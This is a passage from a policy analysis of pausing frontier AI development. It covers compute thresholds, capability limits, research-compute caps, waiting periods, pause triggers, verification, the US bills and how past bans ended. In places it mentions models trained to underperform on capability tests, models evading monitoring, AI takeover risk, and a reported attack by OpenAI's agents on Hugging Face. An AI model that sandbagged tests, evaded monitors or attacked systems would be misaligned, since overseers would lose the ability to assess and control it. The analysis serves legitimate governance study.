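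The effect of a pause on risk also depends on when it starts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that holds its best system at one level while computing power keeps growing. In the model, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.03 to cumulative risk during the wait and reduces it by 0.20 afterwards. A pause that starts after about 13 months raises cumulative risk, because the system on hold is by then dangerous itself. The laboratory has more computing power after a pause, so it passes through the later, riskier stages faster. The reduction depends largely on the assumption, which many people would dispute, that this is safer because the laboratory spends less time in those stages. People who worry about an overhang of computing power expect this speed to be the main danger.

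If one country pauses alone, its rivals can overtake it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) estimates that this would take about 12 months. However, its model assumes a one-year catch-up time, so the result does not independently confirm the AI Futures Project's estimate for China.

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. For example, an exemption for national security might move AI work to the military, and pausing too early might make people unwilling to pause again. He gives no probabilities, so the list shows only that *R* could be negative. He worries less about a pause in which a leading company uses up its own head start, because it ends when a competitor catches up. A strictly enforced international ban has no such limit, and he thinks it is more likely to become permanent.

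### Objections to these calculations

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström argues that Bostrom's calculations ignore what people want. He thinks few ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but he is probably right that most would refuse anything close to 97 percent. He also argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

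Jan Kulveit, commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adds that a count of healthy years leaves out people's wishes for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he was working out what follows from one moral view, which he doesn't fully endorse, and that people can study a trade-off without deciding who should make the choice. His reply is a fair defence of the calculation but a weaker one of "swift to harbor", which readers will naturally take as advice.

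The break-even rule has a similar weakness. Under the rule, a 1 percent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain deaths of 82 million people. Jones concedes that many people would consider extinction worse, and for them a smaller reduction in risk would justify a pause. The rule also obscures a conflict between different people's interests. Someone who is 90 or seriously ill may not survive a two-year pause, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait and has more to lose from a catastrophe. For this reason, Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off favours a faster launch.

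### Which inputs matter most

In this calculation, the death tolls from past bans serve only as rough guides to how much benefit a delay might forgo. If German pollution deaths after the reactor closures were half the usual estimate, no figure in the break-even table would change. But if a pause raised the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point instead of lowering it by one, it would cause 82 million expected deaths instead of preventing 82 million. And if a pause meant to last one year lasted 30, the yearly loss of benefits would be repeated 30 times, whatever the true death toll of the restrictions on DDT.

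## What to restrict and what should trigger a frontier AI pause

Whether an AI pause lowers the risk of catastrophe depends partly on what it restricts and what triggers it. Most calls for slower development specify neither, and Leicht (2026) warns in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that policymakers will adopt a flawed method if nobody works out a better one first. A government could restrict large training runs, models above a certain level of ability, the computing power that companies use for research, or the use of new models to build their successors.

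### Training above a compute threshold

A compute threshold covers any model whose training takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) favoured this measure because it correlates with capability, developers know it early, and outsiders can check it. They wanted to use it to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny, which is a more modest use than deciding which models a pause would cover. An order by President Biden, since rescinded, made companies report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's AI safety law uses a compute threshold and revenue to decide which companies must meet its transparency rules, according to GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*.

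On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A pause with a limit of 10²⁶ would therefore have let Anthropic train most of its 2026 models. Sam McCandlish, another of the company's founders, added that rules based on a 10²⁶ threshold alone had not covered the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face and other targets. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

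David Sacks objected that 10²⁵ FLOP is about 100 times below the training compute of the leading models. Most of the 2026 Claude models exceed that level by less than tenfold, though the largest may exceed it by more. At the rates Barnett cites, better algorithms would offset a tenfold cut in compute within 7 to 25 months.

A lower threshold is also harder to enforce, because a company can reach it with fewer chips. In training, an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A company needs about 32,000 of them to reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, and that many are hard to hide. It needs only about 3,200 to reach 10²⁵ in the same time, and 320 to reach 10²⁴.

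Companies can also make a model much more capable with little extra computation. OpenAI turned GPT-4o into its first reasoning model, o1, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards its successes. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, o1 scored 77 percent on a test of graduate-level science, up from GPT-4o's 48 percent. The law firm Cravath (2026) notes that training a model on a stronger model's outputs, called distillation, can have a similar effect.

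Past bans give fairly strong grounds for expecting companies to evade a compute threshold. Manufacturers replaced bisphenol A with a very similar chemical, and AI companies would likewise switch to methods that keep them just below the threshold. The threshold is still a sensible way to decide which companies must report and admit inspectors, because misclassifying a company for those purposes would do little harm.

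### Models above a capability level

A capability limit applies to what a model can do, however its developer trained it, but capability is hard to measure. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

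Kaplan welcomed the idea but raised three objections to using loss as a limit. First, loss does not account for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on a combined measure of ability, against 149 for o3, as 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Second, a company could easily make its loss figure worse without weakening the model. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models with the wrong goals. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

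Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) similarly thinks monitoring and AI's share of development work deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance scores.

Companies could evade any capability test by training a model to do badly on it. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks, which should bring out hidden ability, and by searching the company's records for signs of deliberate underperformance. Someone other than the developer would have to do the testing. In the Wuhan virus project, American officials relied on the researchers to report their own results, and the two sides later disputed whether a report was late. That is only one case, but a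 company with billions of dollars at stake has more reason to delay such a report than a scientist does.

### Computing power spent on AI research

Another option is to limit how much of its computing power a company may spend on making models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how companies could account for this:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the user, the type of chip and the hours.
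2. It classifies each job by whether the work contributes to more capable models, using AI for most of the sorting and people for the rest.
3. It publishes the totals, and an independent auditor checks them.

In their example, a company spends 64 percent of its computing power on capabilities, 19 percent on customers and 4 percent on other research. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any single detail.

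A percentage cap on research computing weakens as companies buy more chips. Cutting research's share from 64 to 15 percent reduces research computing to less than a quarter of its old level, but if a company's total computing doubled every year, its research computing would return to that level in about two years. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests a fixed amount as one alternative, such as a tenth of what a company spends on computing at the end of 2026.

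Companies might disguise research as serving customers. For example, an AI company could sell an outside firm access to its models, and the firm would use them to generate training data and sell the data back. The AI Futures Project would forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' conversations.

The cap would not obviously give China the lead. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that American AI computing power is about nine times China's. If American companies cut their research computing to a quarter of its current level, they would still have about twice as much as Chinese companies, assuming both now devote similar shares of their computing to research.

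The Montreal Protocol's limits on CFC production give moderate support for capping the amount of computing power used to develop frontier AI. But unlike a tonne of CFC, which does a fixed amount of damage, an hour of computing on a given chip produces more AI progress each year as algorithms improve, so regulators would have to keep lowering the cap.

### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

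The waiting period Amodei wants in law would initially last 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. It applies to each model that advances the frontier, and only to research meant to make future models more capable. Anthropic has also moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January 2027. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend this delay if it is not satisfied with its safety and security work by January.

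Lifland estimated the effects with the AI Futures Project's model of how AI could automate its own development. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same model separately in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90 day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
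| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |

Lifland's figures are the middle of wide ranges. He generously assumes that the 60–90 day wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. Lifland also thinks the model behind these figures slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay, which is tiny because the company's other research continues. Gould and Bostock got similar results, but they used the same model, so their agreement cannot show that it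 is right.

The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous model while they wait. Suppose a new model would let them work 20 percent faster. In 60 days with the old one, they finish what would have taken 50 days with the new one, so the wait delays them by only 10 days. If the new model would triple their speed, the wait delays them by 40 days. The measure therefore slows development most when AI is speeding it up most, which is also when development is most dangerous.

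This changes the result of Häggström's method, which adds up the waits as if all progress stopped during each one. By that method, Amodei's proposal would gain 12 to 18 months, but on the modelled figures it would gain only about a third of that. A longer wait would gain more. Westover suggests six months, and the AI Futures Project suggests about nine. In their forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps on research computing as similar to waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more lasting benefits.

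No past restriction closely resembles a waiting period for frontier AI, because no earlier technology contributed so much to designing its successor. The 2012 pause in bird flu research is evidence that a small group of laboratories will keep to a short halt on clearly defined work, but it doesn't show how much danger such a halt postpones.

### Research caps or safety cases

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about which restriction to rely on most. Amodei would have the government block models whose safety lags behind their capabilities. One popular method is a safety case, in which a company argues that its model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors are not convinced, the company has to stop until it has dealt with their concerns.

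Westover's main objection is that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on their own judgement under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and he expects them to approve dangerous models. The rule would also come too late for some dangers, such as spies stealing a company's methods before it has built anything that needs a safety case. Rivals have little reason to believe a company that promises to stop once things become dangerous, whereas slowing down now requires a sacrifice that shows the company is serious. Westover concedes that safety cases could also hold up useful models for too long.

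In August, the AI Futures Project itself described the advantages of judging risk directly. A cap provides most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, but extra time is more useful later, when researchers have better models to study. A cap also gives a company no reason to choose a safer but less efficient design, and it does not remove a model that auditors have caught misbehaving. The project's best guess was that a limit on assessed risk would be the ideal system once competent assessors existed.

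Its illustrative limit would let each company run a 1 percent risk of an irreversible AI takeover every month, which is far looser than ordinary safety regulation. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and 1 percent a month is about 14,000 times that rate. Three companies at the limit would reach a combined risk of about 40 percent in 17 months.

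Drug regulators have required proof of safety for longer than regulators in any other field, and they can rely on clinical trials. Even so, the 1962 drug amendments seem to have made new drugs much more expensive to develop. The American panel that replaced the 2014 virus pause had no comparable method for measuring risk, and AI auditors today are closer to that panel than to drug regulators. This is a fairly good reason to start with caps and add safety cases as the auditors' methods improve, although two fields are a small sample.

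### What could set off a pause

A fixed date is the hardest trigger to dispute. Larsen and Dean's cap would start on a fixed date. The Montreal Protocol's production cuts did too, and the advance notice gave chemical companies time to prepare substitutes. But nobody knows how capable models will be when the date arrives, and AI companies could rush through large training runs beforehand.

A capability test ties the pause more closely to the danger. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes that the government specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move resources from that work into safety or wider use of existing AI. The AI Futures Project is confident that strong measures make sense once companies would rather lay off all their programmers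 than stop using AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They warn that models may have passed more dangerous points by the time everyone agrees that this one has arrived.

Incidents have led to many past restrictions. Thalidomide led to the 1962 drug amendments, the Fukushima meltdowns to Germany's reactor closures, and mishandled anthrax and smallpox to the 2014 US pause on some virus experiments. An incident creates support for acting quickly, but officials often restrict something other than what went wrong. Thalidomide was unsafe, yet the best-known requirement in the 1962 amendments was proof that drugs worked. The experiments paused in 2014 did not involve anthrax or smallpox. Because this mismatch is common, legislators should decide in advance which kinds of AI incident would lead to which restrictions.

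If an incident can trigger a pause, companies have a reason to hide incidents, or to avoid tests in which a model might misbehave. Compulsory reporting would help with the first problem. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

The last option is a finding by a government official or agency. Officials can consider secret information and dangers that no test covers, but they can also be slow, biased or wrong, as they were about swine flu in 1976. The AI Futures Project worries that a government could use findings about risk to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a uniform cap. Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements, but prefers such judgements to letting the companies judge themselves.

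### Acting on early warning or on proof

A government can set each of these triggers to respond to weak or strong evidence. Suppose companies train 200 frontier models, ten of which are dangerous. One government pauses development whenever a test gives some cause for suspicion, while another waits until it is nearly certain that a model is dangerous.

| | Pause on early warning | Pause on proof |
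|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models stopped, out of 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Safe models stopped, out of 190 | 19 | 2 |
| Total pauses | 28 | 6 |

The first government imposes 22 more pauses and stops five more dangerous models. If each pause delays the whole field by two months, and AI would have averted a tenth of all deaths, the additional pauses cause about 23 million deaths. By the break-even rule, the additional pauses are worth it if each of those five models has more than about a 1 in 1,800 chance of killing everyone and pausing removes that danger.

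However, two-thirds of the first government's pauses would be unnecessary. After several false alarms, companies would have a stronger case in court and the public might ignore the next warning. The second government would repeat Britain's mistake over asbestos by relying on evidence about older conditions, and six dangerous models would go ahead while it waited.

A government can reduce both errors by matching the response to the evidence. Early signs would justify easily reversed measures such as inspections, a waiting period or a modest cap, and stronger evidence would justify a halt. The histories of asbestos and leaded petrol support this fairly strongly, because cheap early measures such as dust control and independent research would have saved many people before anyone had proved the full danger. These cases don't show how to handle a harm that arrives without early signs.

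### Exemptions for medicine and safety research

Exemptions have helped some past restrictions and undermined others. An exemption for disease control kept DDT available against malaria, and officials let ten projects resume during the 2014 pause on some virus research. But the Montreal Protocol's exemption for gases that factories use as ingredients has allowed more leaks than governments expected.

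The AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States contains no exemption for medical research. It may not need one, because a cap on AI companies' research would free computing power for their customers, including hospitals and drug companies. An exemption for training new general-purpose models would be much riskier, even if a company promised to use them for medicine, because a model that can plan drug research may also be able to plan AI research.

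Safety research is harder to separate from the work a pause is meant to stop. The AI Futures Project would at first reserve about 5 percent of computing power for published safety research. That share is low enough that companies would do little harm if they used it all on capabilities, and the project would raise it to perhaps 25 percent once the rules worked. Researchers could ask auditors for permission to keep particular code secret. Under a waiting period, the project would ideally let companies use new models for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop those exemptions if they proved too easy to abuse.

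How much computing power safety research gets may matter more than where that power comes from. In the model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), shifting more computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger is smaller. The best rule that also cuts capabilities research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point. This result depends on how much safety research achieves with a given amount of computing power, which nobody has measured well. The model also limits how long a regulator may delay any new capability, so it does not test a long pause.

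### Checking compliance

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the easier parts of AI development to verify, because inspectors can measure it and only a few companies have enough for frontier development. Within one country, auditors with the same access as employees could check what the chips are doing. The AI Futures Project thinks that interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if penalties were harsh, and that AI systems could help read the records. A company could erase such a system's memory afterwards to protect its trade secrets.

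Anthropic already works with independent evaluators inside the company, and the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues report. To enforce a cap, these evaluators and auditors would still need the kind of records that Larsen and Dean describe.

Checking whether another country is complying is much harder. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require countries to declare runs above 10²². Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a facility that inspectors could monitor. At typical speeds, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a cluster too small to require monitoring could not easily be used to break the training limit.

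Better algorithms threaten that margin. After Anthropic's disclosure, backslashN (2026) worried in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that small unmonitored clusters may soon be dangerous, if they are not already. A reader replied that Anthropic's newest and largest models probably still exceed 10²⁶. Even so, the disclosure strengthens the case for covering research as well as training, as the draft treaty does.

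The AI Futures Project also wants governments to develop hardware that would let inspectors confirm that chips are only running existing models. It thinks that without such preparation, countries that agreed to pause might each have to switch off most of their AI chips for a while. Experience with older treaties supports spending money on this. The Soviet Union cheated for years on the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, while air measurements revealed illegal CFC production.

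### What the bills in Congress would allow

The three main bills in Congress would give the government some of these powers.

| Proposal | What the government could restrict | What would set it off | Main gap as a tool for pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Dangerous models | A government decision after an evaluation | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | The release of any advanced model without approval | Every planned release | A company may be able to use an unapproved model for its own research |
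| SAFE AI Act | Growth in capabilities, inputs to development, and models that pose a serious and immediate danger | An agency rule, or a finding of danger | Most powers start after 18 months |

The FRONTIER Act has changed since Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July. The first version would have set uniform national standards to avoid differing state laws, with audits, risk assessments and incident reports that depended on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in force, as do the other two bills. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models caused to third parties.

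Anthropic had circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent. Amodei asks for more in his November essay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes his view that a federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that a company that obeys it should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness.

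Only the SAFE AI Act would let an agency impose something like a research cap. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most of its powers would not start until July 2028. Some members of the AI Futures Project expect AI to have taken over programming entirely by then. The act's emergency authority would be available almost at once, but officials could use it only after finding a serious and immediate danger, which requires evidence closer to proof than to early warning.

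## How bans have ended and how an AI pause could be lifted

A law that lets officials start an AI pause also needs a way to end it. Past restrictions have lasted from four days to more than fifty years, and their planned length poorly predicted how long they lasted. The long ones ended more often because a government decided it wanted the technology's benefits than because scientists had settled the original safety question, which was the reason in only a few cases.

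### Planned and actual lengths

| Restriction | Start | Planned length | Actual length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil supersonic flight over US land | 1973 | None set | At least 53 years | Repeal proposed in 2026 on the president's orders |
| Eight older German reactors | March 2011 | 3 months | Permanent | A law replaced the moratorium |
| Nuclear power in Italy | 1987 | None set | About 39 years | A 2026 law preparing for new reactors |
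| New reactors in Belgium | 2003 | None set | 22 years | Repeal by parliament |
| New reactors in Switzerland | 2018 | None set | Almost 9 years so far | Parliament has voted to lift it, and voters decide in 2027 |
| New modified crops in the EU | 1998 | Until new labelling rules | Almost 6 years | The new rules and a trade dispute |
| Modified crops in South Australia | 2004 | Until 2025, after extensions | 16 years | A new government and its review |
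| AstraZeneca vaccine in Germany | 15 March 2021 | Until an EU review | 4 days | The review favoured the vaccine |
| AstraZeneca vaccine in Denmark | 11 March 2021 | 2 weeks | Permanent | Officials dropped the vaccine |
| Johnson & Johnson vaccine in the US | 13 April 2021 | A few days | 10 days | A review, which added a warning |

In the 1960s and 1970s, American officials' tests of how people reacted to sonic booms caused a public backlash. Researchers could not identify a level of boom that people would accept, so in 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over land rather than limiting boom levels. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency already thought that aircraft might one day fly supersonic without a boom reaching the ground, and it allowed test flights under special permits. But it set no date for checking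 whether this had become possible. It proposed noise limits for supersonic aircraft in 1990 and withdrew them four years later because it wanted more research.

In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land within 180 days. The agency published its proposal in July 2026, seven months after that deadline, and the ban was still in force in late August, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Under the proposal, aircraft could exceed the speed of sound if the pressure of any boom on the ground was no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, about one-eighteenth of Concorde's. New airliners would still have to wait for noise standards for take-off and landing. The president's order sets a June 2027 deadline for the final standards, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026).

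### Nuclear bans made permanent and nuclear bans repealed

Germany's government planned its 2011 moratorium as a three-month safety check. But according to BASE's *After Fukushima*, a history by the federal office for nuclear waste safety, an ethics commission concluded that Germany could give up nuclear power within a decade, and a law that took effect in August kept the eight idle reactors shut for good. Germany's report for the EU's safety tests found its reactors highly robust, but this reopened none of them because no rule linked good results to a restart.

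The moratorium was also legally weak. Officials had ordered the closures without independent advice on the plants' safety. Germany's highest administrative court held that the forced closure of one plant, Biblis, was unlawful, according to World Nuclear News' *German nuclear shutdown unlawful*. Clean Energy Wire's *Legal disputes over nuclear phase-out* puts the power companies' claims over the moratorium at €875 million. When Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, the government extended the phase-out slightly past its planned end, letting the last three reactors run until April 2023, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Germany*.

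A 2003 Belgian law banned new reactors and limited existing ones to 40 years of operation. Parliament postponed several closures, then repealed the core of the law in May 2025 by 102 votes to 8, according to Climate Change Laws of the World's *Act on nuclear energy for industrial electricity production* (2003). Denmark has had a nuclear power ban for 40 years, and its parliament has approved a study of whether to use nuclear power, according to World Nuclear News' *Belgium reverses phase-out policy as Denmark reconsiders nuclear*.

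Italy's Senate gave final approval to a return to nuclear power in September 2026. The law gives the government 12 months to write rules for licensing, safety and waste, but does not authorise any reactors (Zampano 2026, *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy*). The government cites rising demand for electricity, climate targets and insecure energy supplies since Russia invaded Ukraine. Supporters also hope that smaller reactors will be safer, but the main reasons for the return are the benefits of nuclear power, not any new finding about the accidents that Italians feared when they voted against it in 1987 and 2011.

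Swiss voters approved a ban on new reactors in 2017, and parliament voted to lift it in June 2026. A coalition of opponents then submitted 131,793 signatures, according to Greenpeace Suisse's *Référendum contre la Loi sur l’énergie nucléaire déposé* (2026). Forcing a referendum required 50,000. The vote is on 28 February 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power, foie gras and naturalisation*.

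### Modified crops in Europe and Australia

The EU stopped approving genetically modified crops without formally adopting a moratorium, according to InforMEA, a database of environmental law. In June 1999, after several months without an approval, five governments announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing modified food. When the United States complained to the World Trade Organization, the EU denied that it had a moratorium, but the WTO panel found that one had existed from June 1999 to August 2003, as the USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* records.

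The halt ended on 19 May 2004, after the new labelling rules took effect. According to Scott's *Euro GM moratorium ends*, national governments could not agree on whether an insect-resistant sweetcorn was safe, so the European Commission approved it without them. The approval allowed people to eat the corn but not to grow it in Europe. USTR, the American trade office, argued that a few approvals did not amount to lifting the moratorium. It had a point, since European farmers still grow very few modified crops and a 2015 law lets each country ban them. American industry groups said the halt had cost exporters about $300 million a year, according to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium*. That figure comes from the exporters and leaves out any benefit to Europeans.

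South Australia's ban on genetically modified (GM) crops shows how much a review can depend on an election. The previous government had left the ban set to run until 2025, but a new government elected in 2018 commissioned a review from the economist Kym Anderson, *Independent Review of the South Australian GM Food Crop Moratorium* (Anderson, 2019). By October 2019 the ban was the only statewide one left on the Australian mainland, according to a speech in the Parliament of South Australia (2019). Anderson estimated that farmers had lost between A$11 million and A$33 million in income over 15 years, or at most A$2.2 million a year, according to InDaily's *Moratorium on GM crops costs SA farmers millions, review finds* (2019). The state agriculture department's summary, PIRSA's *Reviews and consultation of GM crops*, gives only the top figure. Anderson also found that the ban had discouraged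 research and had not earned the state's farmers the higher prices for unmodified crops that its supporters had hoped for.

Paull (2019), in *A Review of the Independent Review*, objected that Anderson had promoted modified crops for two decades and was not independent. He also noted that 168 of the 216 public submissions were in favor of keeping the ban. The submissions came from people who chose to write in, so they are weak evidence of public opinion and no evidence about the cost. Anderson's views are a reason to check his figures, but they don't show that the figures are wrong. In 2020 the state parliament lifted the ban everywhere except Kangaroo Island.

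### The vaccine suspensions of 2021

In March 2021 doctors reported rare blood clots in people who had received AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine. Denmark suspended the vaccine on 11 March, and Germany, France and Italy followed on 15 March. On 18 March the European Medicines Agency concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks, and Germany, France and Italy resumed using the vaccine the next day. Denmark, which had other vaccines and few infections, extended its suspension and then dropped the vaccine in April. American officials paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six similar cases among nearly seven million recipients, and resumed its use with a warning ten days later.

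The suspensions probably did more damage to confidence in these two vaccines than to confidence in vaccination. In YouGov polls, the share of Italians who thought AstraZeneca's vaccine was safe fell from 54 percent in February 2021 to 36 percent after the suspension. In an American poll by the health research group KFF in April, 46 percent of adults were confident that Johnson & Johnson's vaccine was safe, compared with 69 percent for Pfizer's. But in Denmark, Kim Sønderskov and colleagues found that people remained as willing as before to accept a Covid vaccine. All these surveys measured reactions within weeks, so they can't show how long the distrust lasted. They also can't show how much of the distrust would have arisen from news of the clots without a suspension.

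An experiment with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes helps explain the difference. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues found that people who read an open account of a vaccine's drawbacks became less willing to take it but trusted the health authorities more. A well-explained pause may therefore protect trust in a regulator even as it damages a product's reputation.

We can compare this with the lives at stake using figures that the Winton Centre at Cambridge University published in April 2021. Among 100,000 people in their sixties with a low risk of infection, AstraZeneca's vaccine would prevent about 14 admissions to intensive care over 16 weeks and cause 0.2 cases of serious harm from clots. A four-day delay for a million such people would therefore lead to about five extra admissions. If 36,000 of the million refused the vaccine for the whole 16 weeks, that would do as much harm as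 the delay. Lost confidence could therefore easily have done more harm than the delay, unless the people who refused took another vaccine.

For people in their twenties, the same figures showed slightly more harm than benefit, so the concern about clots was justified for some people. Several countries later reserved the vaccine for older age groups. Davide Faranda and colleagues nevertheless estimated that interrupting vaccination in France and Italy would cause far more deaths than the clots, even under pessimistic assumptions. The suspensions also affected poorer countries. The Democratic Republic of Congo postponed its first vaccinations and later gave up 1.3 million of its 1.7 million doses because it could not use them before they expired.

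### Why well-known bans are a biased sample

Long bans are easier to notice than short ones. Suppose governments impose eleven bans every year, ten that last one year and one that lasts 30. After a few decades, 40 bans are in force at any time, and 30 of them are long. The average ban imposed lasts less than four years, but the average among those in force is almost 23 years. Anyone who lists the bans people still argue about will similarly overestimate how long bans usually last.

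Several aviation bans were shorter. American officials grounded the DC-10 airliner for 37 days in 1979, Boeing's 787 for about three months in 2013 and the 737 MAX for 20 months from March 2019. Each returned to service after inspections or repairs dealt with a known fault. The table of ten restrictions is therefore good evidence that a three-month moratorium can become permanent, but not of how often that happens.

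### Why bans persist

Often nobody has a duty to review a ban. The FAA expected in 1973 that technology might solve the problem of sonic booms, but it took an act of Congress in 2018 and a presidential order in 2025 to produce a proposal to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land. Apparently in response to this delay, the order requires the final noise standards to include a process for periodic review.

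A ban can also remove the people who would campaign against it. After Concorde retired in 2003, no supersonic airliner remained in service, and few companies had a reason to spend money on changing the American rule until start-ups such as Boom Supersonic appeared. German power companies have demolished some of the reactors that closed in 2011, so no change in the law could restart them. In South Australia the farmers remained, but a loss of A$2.2 million a year spread across the state gave each of them little reason to protest.

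Evidence that an activity is safe may have to come from the activity itself, which a ban prevents. The FAA partly solved this problem by issuing permits for supersonic test flights. In February 2025 the company Boom used one to show that an aircraft could break the sound barrier without a boom reaching the ground. The FAA also based its proposed limit partly on a 1980 study of faint booms that Concorde produced in New England, and Concorde could fly at supersonic speed only because the ban did not cover the ocean. A total ban would have left the agency with much less evidence.

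Finally, the people who benefit from a ban defend it. Noise campaigners and environmental groups were preparing to oppose repeal of the supersonic flight ban before the public comment period closed, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026). The president of the Swiss Greens said lifting the reactor ban would sabotage the growth of renewable energy, as Euronews (2026) reports. Such groups may be right to object, but they would probably oppose repeal even if the original danger had disappeared.

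### Why some restrictions end too soon

Other restrictions end before anyone has answered the question that prompted them, as the 1925 suspension of leaded petrol did. Canada closed its northern cod fishery in 1992 because the fish had almost disappeared, and planned to reopen it after two years. It allowed a small fishery in 1999, before the stock had recovered, and had to close it again in 2003. Restrictions cause immediate losses, while the harm they are meant to prevent is distant. This delays many restrictions and also creates pressure to end them early. If nothing goes wrong during a restriction, some people will conclude that there was never any danger.

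An AI pause would probably be more likely to end too soon than to last too long, at least in its first few years. Unlike the makers of supersonic airliners, AI companies could keep selling their existing products, so they would still have investors who wanted growth and money to spend on lobbying. Governments would also worry that a rival was cheating. Over decades, the pause might become more likely to last too long, because frontier researchers would retire or move to other fields and workers whose jobs it had protected would defend it. Evidence would be scarce however long the pause lasted, because researchers could not fully test models that nobody was allowed to train.

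### Four ways to end an AI pause

Under a sunset clause, the pause lapses on a set date unless legislators renew it. This keeps the pause from continuing through neglect, but it may lapse when the danger is greatest. In the United States, renewal would need the House, the Senate and the president. If each independently had a 60 percent chance of supporting the pause, the chance of renewal would be about 22 percent. If the law instead had no end date and repeal needed all three to oppose the pause, its chance of surviving would be about 94 percent. The default can therefore matter more than whether officials support the pause. The American ban on assault weapons had a ten-year sunset clause and lapsed in 2004 when Congress did not renew it.

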